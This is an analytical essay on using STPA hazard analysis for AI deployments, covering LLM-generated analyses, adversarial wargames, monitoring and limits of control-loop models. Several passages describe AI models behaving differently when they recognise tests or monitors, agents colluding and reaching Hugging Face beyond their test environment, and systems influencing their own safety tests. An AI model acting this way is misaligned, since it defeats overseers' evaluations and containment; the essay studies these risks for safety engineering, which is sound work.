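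Rismani and colleagues tried an early version of PHASE with students on a graduate course about the ethics of intelligent systems. They also introduced it at workshops, including one at Stanford and one at FAccT 2024, an academic conference on fairness in computing. They used the feedback to improve the guideline, and say the pilot with students helped validate it. Such feedback can show whether newcomers can follow the instructions, but not whether they would reach the same results.

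The wording still leaves room for disagreement. One list in the guideline puts an incorrect command under "providing", but the questions after it put it under "not providing", so two careful students could enter the same mistake in different columns. A course would be an easy place to find out how much this matters. Twenty students could analyse one system separately, and the teacher could count how many drew each controller before they compared answers.

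### From seven commands to 250 scenarios

Every command an analyst adds creates work in the later steps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 commands. With four types of unsafe control action per command and four classes of scenario per unsafe control action, the analyst could end up with 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. That is 16 scenarios per command, so doubling the number of commands doubles the number of scenarios, which is not the exponential growth the paper warns of. The total grows much faster only if the analyst also considers combinations of scenarios.

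The analysis of coding agents by Carlucci and colleagues started smaller and grew even more. Seven commands led to 22 unsafe control actions, and a language model then generated about 250 scenarios, roughly 11 for each action. The team checked the scenarios and found them far too detailed for such a simple diagram. A separate run of the language model sorted them into general types, of which the published table lists 35.

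Sorting the scenarios into types made the results readable but lost some detail. One type, "procedural delay", covers every case where an organisation's rules make a decision too slow. An engineer who wants to shorten the delay needs to know whether it comes from a second signature, a committee that meets weekly or an unanswered telephone, because each has a different remedy. A rare scenario may also go unnoticed in a larger group because its wording resembles that of a common one.

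The table is uneven, which suggests some of this happened. It links 11 types of scenario to the oversight team failing to stop an agent that is producing harmful output. Only one type, in which a controller trusts the controlled process too much and stops checking it, is linked to the agent writing code that contains a security flaw or backdoor. Other causes are easy to think of, such as malicious instructions in a file the agent reads or a fault in its training. The original 250 may have included them, but an engineer who relied on the table to prevent hidden flaws would not find them.

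The team could avoid most of this loss by using the 35 types as an index to the full list instead of a replacement for it. A person could then read the scenarios that fit badly into a type, which are the ones a summary is most likely to distort.

### A thousand hazards for two dollars

Language models can produce long lists with little effort. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an assistant that recommends walking trails. They based it on an existing assistant inside ChatGPT that looks up trails in a database and answers requests, such as for a dog-friendly route. They chose a product that looks harmless because they want developers to analyse hazards even when nobody's life is at stake.

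The model first suggested stakeholders, meaning people and organisations with an interest in the assistant, including indirect ones such as local businesses. It then turned their values into losses and looked for hazards that could lead to each loss. It produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards from 20 stakeholders. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under a person's supervision.

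Some of the hazards were useful, such as the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without such an analysis. Others were hardly hazards. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing solution and assumes that a dashboard is the right one. Even after merging, the list was at least five times as long as the seven to ten hazards that the STPA handbook recommends.

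Hong and colleagues chose three hazards and prompted the model for controls that would prevent them or limit the harm, which gave 10 to 15 ideas for each hazard. They selected and combined some of these, drew the new control structure, and examined one command in it, data scientists' decision to change the underlying language model. The model generated scenarios in which the data scientists upgraded too early because they trusted a new version without testing how it worked with the trail database, or reacted too late because they had too much data to look through.

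This second round exposed a weakness in the researchers' own design. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the assistant, but nothing ensured that anyone looked at it. They then proposed automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a named person to check in with the operator every month. A conventional review might have found the same weakness.

The researchers did not measure how many of the suggestions were correct. They report that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they worry that developers without safety training will rely too heavily on the model or analyse hazards superficially. The model also shifts more work to reviewing its output than it eliminates. At one minute each, reading 1,159 hazards would take a person over 19 hours.

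### How good are the answers?

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of the aircraft wheel brakes from the STPA handbook, along with losses, hazards and examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. Raters who knew STPA then judged the quality of each answer.

| Answers from GPT-4o | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
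| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

This looks much better than the results of the earlier tests they summarise, in which a model got about half of its answers right, or fewer. But the score for scenarios is hard to accept. The hazards in the prompt included several that the handbook had taken from other systems, such as a satellite being unable to collect scientific data. The model linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to these hazards, and the raters marked all 22 as correct and useful.

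In an analysis of an aircraft's brakes, one of the 22 scenarios was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. The researchers defined an incorrect scenario as one that does not concern the system or its surroundings, so this one was incorrect by their own definition. They defend the 22 by saying that a scenario may link directly to a hazard without an unsafe control action. That is true, but it doesn't connect a satellite to the brakes. Without the 22, the share of useful scenarios falls from 98% to 54%.

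The paper prints the first five scenarios, and none mentions the brakes. All five describe component failures, such as a malfunctioning autopilot or a broken wing, which older methods already cover.

The unsafe control actions were better, probably because each one had to name a command from the diagram, which kept the model from writing about a satellite. This supports giving a model small, well-defined tasks. However, the ratings cover only what the model wrote. To find out what it missed, the researchers would have needed a separate list for comparison. The published handbook would have been a poor choice because the model may have seen it in training.

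Checking existing work may suit a model better than writing new scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which losses could follow from which hazards in five of the handbook's examples. It found every link the handbook lists and suggested some extra ones. At least one of these was a fair correction, because the handbook does not link a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with injury to a bystander. A person can accept or reject a suggestion like this in seconds.

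GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. Tetteh and colleagues had two pairs of models analyse the program described above, treating the program itself as the system that might cause harm. They checked the analyses for eight precautions, such as recording every request to the model and treating outside documents as untrusted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together found all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version found three. The gap is less certain than it looks, because the researchers scored the analyses by searching for key phrases, and the GPT-4o pair found six in a run without special instructions.

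Instructions can also improve the results. The researchers wrote 20 requests intended to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out a type of unsafe control action. Adding 21 specific rules for hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

Their program then checks the finished analysis for faults such as vague requirements and unverified standards. If it finds any, it will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason. This check should catch a constraint that requires only a "timely" response, but it would not catch that a nurse is missing from the diagram.

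A developer of AI agents has a further problem if it uses its own model to analyse agents built on that model. Carlucci and colleagues list a system's influence over its own safety tests as a hazard, and hazard analysis is part of the same process as those tests. The developer could reduce the risk by using another company's model and having people draw the control structure.

### Measuring the effort

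Mylius answers the usual objections about the expense and effort of using STPA at an AI company. The company can start with the loss that worries it most and leave the others for later, although it still needs a detailed control structure. It can reuse much of that structure for other products. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and outside experts are available. Mylius also argues that software faults are far more expensive to correct late in development, and cites Google's pilot as evidence that a small team can produce useful results.

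A particular company cannot tell from any of this whether the method is worth its time, so Mylius proposes that developers without a structured method run a small pilot. One or two people would choose a single threat, such as an agent stealing data, and interview the staff who know the system. They would draw the control structure, write the unsafe control actions and scenarios, and compare these with the risks the company had already identified. If they found a new risk, the company would design a remedy and they would repeat the analysis to see whether it worked. The company would record the hours spent, the number of new scenarios and how serious the associated losses were.

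Suppose the pilot takes 300 hours and produces 40 new scenarios, five of which lead the company to change something. The company could then decide whether the changes were worth an average of 60 hours each.

As proposed, the pilot would favour STPA, because the new team would begin after the company had finished its first list. To make the comparison fairer, a second team could spend another 300 hours on the company's existing method. If that team's work led to three changes, each would have taken 100 hours, and STPA would have a modest advantage. If it also led to five, the company would have learned that it needed more time for hazard analysis, not necessarily a new method.

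The pilot could also measure how much analysts agree. If the company assigned two people, they could each draw the control structure before seeing the other's, then record every controller that only one of them had included. A language model could draw a third diagram. This would add perhaps a few days to the work, and any controller missing from one of the diagrams would be one the company might have overlooked with a single analyst.

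## Where does the control-loop model break down?

More analysts can find a controller that the first one missed, but they can't help if a feedback loop describes the system poorly. The loop suits a machine such as a boiler, which is controlled by one thermostat, doesn't look for weaknesses in it, and burns the same way whether or not anyone measures the temperature. The owner also knows where the boiler ends and what would count as an accident. An AI deployment can differ in each of these respects.

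### Opponents who adapt

Because STPA is a worst-case method, the analyst does not have to estimate what an attacker wants or how likely an attack is. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec. The analyst asks why the system could enter a vulnerable state that a threat can exploit, rather than focusing on the threat as the immediate cause of a loss. Young and Leveson intend STPA-Sec to supplement existing security methods, with security specialists, operations staff and system experts working together.

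STPA needs little change to cover deliberate attacks. In slides from 2019, Leveson defines vulnerabilities the same way as hazards. The first three steps stay the same, and in the fourth the team adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. At the retailer, a supervisor who sees a normal refund rate will not suspend the agent, whether the monitor has miscounted or an intruder has altered its report. A second, independent source of information would help in both cases.

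STPA doesn't use probabilities, which is an advantage when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. If two independent safeguards each fail on one day in 100, both will fail by chance on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. But a thief who needs both to fail will try to make them fail together, so the calculation would be falsely reassuring.

But a list of scenarios doesn't change as an opponent learns. Suppose the retailer normally owes 200 refunds an hour and the monitor raises the alarm above 400. Fraudsters who have worked out that threshold could make 200 false claims an hour, worth £100 each, and pass the retailer's £50,000 limit in two and a half hours without triggering the alarm. A misapplied policy would stay below the threshold only by luck. The 100-minute delay calculated earlier was the worst case for a fault, and an opponent could cause a longer one.

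A defender of STPA can reply that the method already leads to this scenario. The question that turned up the Christmas rush, how wrong refunds could look normal to a working monitor, would turn up the fraudsters too. The retailer could then have staff check refunds at random. If half of an hour's refunds are false, the chance that a check of 10 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

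This check works no matter who caused the wrong refunds. Still, fraudsters who learn about it may bring better forged receipts, and staff may then approve the refunds they examine. The analyst can repeat the analysis after each new safeguard, but STPA doesn't predict what fraudsters will try next.

A wargame can supply that opponent. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes one held at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In the scenario, one person uses an AI agent to supervise a swarm of drones that guards a perimeter. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose safeguards. The attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the design, planned their attacks with a modified version of the method.

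The two teams listed the same four losses and most of the same hazards. The attackers could do this from outside because hazards depend more on what a system does than on how it was built. The defenders missed one hazard on the attackers' list, that a drone becomes uncontrollable.

| Result | Attacks (out of 21) |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the defenders' system | 20 |
| Not anticipated by the defenders | 11 |
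| At least partly successful | 10 |

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but on these figures the defenders anticipated just under half. The slides do not show how many of the 10 successful attacks were among the 11 surprises. The defenders needed a better list of attacks if nearly all of them were, but if many were not, they had foreseen those attacks and chosen weak safeguards. No other team defended the same system with a different method, so the score cannot show whether STPA-Sec did well or badly. At least one outcome also remained undecided pending a practical test of the attack.

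The exercise did keep both teams thinking about the whole system. According to Walsh and colleagues, earlier research at the institute found that people who test generative AI by attacking it tend to concentrate on the model and neglect its connection to real harm. A control structure shows them other parts of the system to examine.

Other researchers have tried to fix STPA-Sec itself. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the method for neglecting problems that affect security but not safety, such as the confidentiality of data. It proposes a version that follows the movement of data, and compares the two versions on a digital car key. Analysts can partly address this criticism through their choice of losses, as both wargame teams did when they listed the loss of sensitive information. But a control diagram can still omit a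 path that carries customers' records but no commands, and a leak could occur there.

*Maritime Cybersecurity as a Contested Control System* builds the interaction with an adversary into an STPA-Sec framework for American shipping. It reports that the framework improved the identification of unsafe control actions and poor feedback in scenario-based validation. A real adversary would be a harder test, because they need not follow the scenarios.

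### When the system responds to observation

An AI system can also disrupt the control loop without any outside attacker, by behaving differently when it is measured. Feedback normally helps a controller because the process behaves the same way whether or not anyone measures it. Drivers, by contrast, slow down for a speed camera, so although the camera records their speed correctly, its records are a poor guide to their speed on the rest of the road.

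In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In STPA's terms, this is the quality of the feedback. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers expected.

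A developer can learn much less from safety tests if the agent recognises some of them. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of an agent and sees no harmful action. By a standard rule of statistics, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. But if the agent recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. For an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day, this raises the limit from about 30 harmful actions a day to about 300.

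If the agent recognises every test, the results place no limit on how differently it might behave in real work, and running more tests of the same kind will not help. The developer may not know which of these situations applies. Tests can also make the agent look less safe than it is, since an agent that treats a test as a game might take risks that it would avoid in real work.

STPA can represent this problem. An analyst could write the unsafe control action "the release committee approves the agent when its good results depend on it recognising the tests". The scenario leading to this action would resemble the one with the intelligence agency's sampled chats, in which accurate feedback led to a false conclusion. The analyst can then use the diagram to find every other command that relies on the same results, such as a decision to reduce human review.

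An analyst who finds this problem still lacks the information, but can propose safeguards that need less of it. A cap on the number and value of refunds limits the retailer's loss however the agent behaves when nobody is looking. The retailer can also compare its bank statements with the goods customers have returned, because the agent produces neither.

Monitoring all real work in the same way would also help, because the agent would have no unmonitored work in which to behave differently. Tests would still differ from real work, though, and some dangers are too serious to wait and see how the agent handles them outside a test.

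These replies work best when a numerical cap can limit the harm. The retailer can set a limit of £50,000, but a developer whose agent does open-ended research may not know what to cap, and will have to rely more on feedback that it has reason to doubt. In that case, STPA can show that the control loop is inadequate but not how to fix it.

### Many controllers, or none

Barrett and colleagues name four arrangements that their prompts for analysts do not fully address:

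- several AI agents
- AI systems that improve themselves or modify their own training or architecture
- systems in which no single controller exists
- controllers that combine people and AI

When a system has several agents, each command may be right on its own but wrong in combination with the others. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that sends out replacements. A customer with a faulty toaster asks both agents for help and gets £100 and a new toaster, when the retailer owed only one of the two.

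Ordinary STPA can express this, because the context of an unsafe control action can include another controller's command. For example, the refund agent issues a refund when the replacement agent has already sent a toaster. But the analyst still has to think of that context. A more systematic search would examine every pair of commands, which means n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n commands. The seven commands in Carlucci and colleagues' diagram would make a manageable 21 pairs, but 46 commands would make 1,035. Sorting the pairs into categories of unsafe coordination, as in the comparison on unmanned aircraft, could shorten the search.

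Shared authority is another problem for the control-loop model. In *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, Axelsson (2020) considers independent systems that share responsibility for the whole. He looks for a single framework for safety, security and privacy because these risks affect one another. The retailer faces shared authority if one company supplies its AI model and another handles its payments. The supplier can change the model and the payment company can delay a refund, but neither can direct the other, and the retailer controls only its own contracts with them.

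An analyst can draw all three companies inside one boundary and ask who must ensure that a change to the model does not cause wrong refunds. Finding that nobody has this responsibility is useful, because the retailer can then negotiate for advance notice of changes, or a regulator can require it. But STPA does not create the missing authority, so the gap remains if none of the companies will accept the responsibility.

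A diagram can also omit connections that nobody meant to create. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's agents collaborated before the attack on Hugging Face. Designers who believed the agents were working separately would have drawn no arrows between them. An analyst can look for such links by drawing each shared service as a box and asking which agents can write to it and which can read from it. With 100 agents and three shared services, that means checking at most 300 connections, whereas checking every pair of agents would mean checking 4,950.

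It may not even be clear what belongs in a box on the control diagram. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether "the agent" in the same incident was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy together with its memory and tools, or the whole group. He argues that the answer matters because each one gives people something different to fix.

Suppose the retailer runs 10 copies of its refund agent, which share a file of notes. One copy misreads the coffee machine policy and writes in the file that all products qualify. The supervisor suspends that copy, but the other nine have read the note and carry on. The suspension looks like a success if the analyst has drawn each copy as a separate agent, but if the copies and their notes are drawn as a single agent, the supervisor has stopped only part of it. STPA allows either drawing, so a careful analyst might try both.

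Nobody ordered the nine copies to make the mistake. STPA can treat this influence as information that makes a controller's process model wrong, and can treat bad habits that employees pick up from colleagues the same way. But an analyst who examines one copy at a time may miss that all 10 beliefs come from one mistaken note, and so count the nine copies' agreement with the tenth as nine separate confirmations. Tracing each belief to its source would reveal this.

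An AI system that changes itself may do so faster than a team can analyse it. The PHASE analyst needed more than a working day for each boundary. At that pace, a team analysing a system that altered its own training every night would often be studying an outdated version. The team could treat each alteration as a command that a person must approve, and repeat only the parts of the analysis that it affects. The system would then improve no faster than people could check it, which its developer might not accept.

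Mixed controllers are easier to represent. If an AI model advises the retailer's supervisor, the analyst can draw them as two boxes, and must then ask whether the supervisor ever rejects the advice. A single box labelled "supervisor and adviser" would hide what happens when they disagree.

### Does safety engineering assume too much?

Austin Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). He argues that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it would work, because anyone who tries immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. He says these are the same problems researchers study in agent foundations, a theoretical field that covers questions such as what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals.

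His argument starts from what safety assurance normally needs. The designer draws a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks they cannot control. The designer also specifies the conditions in which the system will operate, because it makes little sense to judge a product in a contrived situation it was never designed for. The safety argument usually covers intended use and leaves out deliberate misuse. It also needs a definition of harm, and definitions vary.

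*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case, a type of assurance case, as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The phrase "in a given context" suggests a reply to Long. An engineer deciding whether a refund agent may pay out £50,000 without approval needs to know what this retailer can change and what it is unwilling to lose, but does not need a theory of agency.

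STPA requires analysts to set the system boundary according to what the organisation can control, and they can do this without defining everything inside it. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a building company repairing a roof. The company can put fences around that roof but not around the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof is outside the boundary.

Long's objection also applies less to STPA than to a safety argument limited to intended use, because STPA considers worst-case environmental conditions and, in STPA-Sec, deliberate misuse.

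Rismani and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally applied STPA where people agree about what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash, whereas people dispute which effects of AI are unacceptable. For example, definitions of "loss of control" differ. In a European code of practice quoted by Barrett and colleagues, the term covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

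Suppose a hospital cannot shut down a scheduling model for a week because other systems depend on it, but its engineers know how to replace it. The hospital has lost control under the first definition but not under the second. Researchers also disagree about whether losing control is a harm in itself or a dangerous state that may lead to one. The answer determines whether an STPA analyst lists loss of control as a loss or a hazard. For this one deployment, it may be enough for the hospital's analyst to choose a definition and write it down, so that anyone who disagrees can see the choice.

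Long's objection is stronger when nobody can describe the deployment. A company that releases a general-purpose model does not know all the ways people will use it, so it cannot list the people affected or the losses they would find unacceptable. A very capable agent might also act far beyond the area its designers control. The agents that reached Hugging Face in July had already done this, and OpenAI's test environment was no longer a useful boundary for the harm they could do.

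Even the worst-case assumption depends on some knowledge of the system. The retailer's analyst assumed that hundreds of customers would ask for refunds every hour, not millions, because hundreds seemed a realistic extreme. To set a realistic extreme for a highly capable agent, an analyst would have to know roughly what the agent could do. Without that knowledge, the analyst could assume that the agent might do anything, but then every hazard would be linked to every loss, and the links would not help anyone choose safeguards.

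Barrett and colleagues accept part of this limit. Their framework does not address alignment (the problem of giving an AI system the right goals) or whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. It assumes such systems exist and helps people reason about how to control them.

A developer could still apply STPA to its own decisions, such as who may use a new model, which tools the model may operate and who can withdraw it. The developer controls those decisions even when it can't foresee every use. The analysis might show that the developer could withdraw the model within an hour of learning about a serious danger, but it would not show that the developer would learn about the danger in time, or that the model was safe regardless of who used it.
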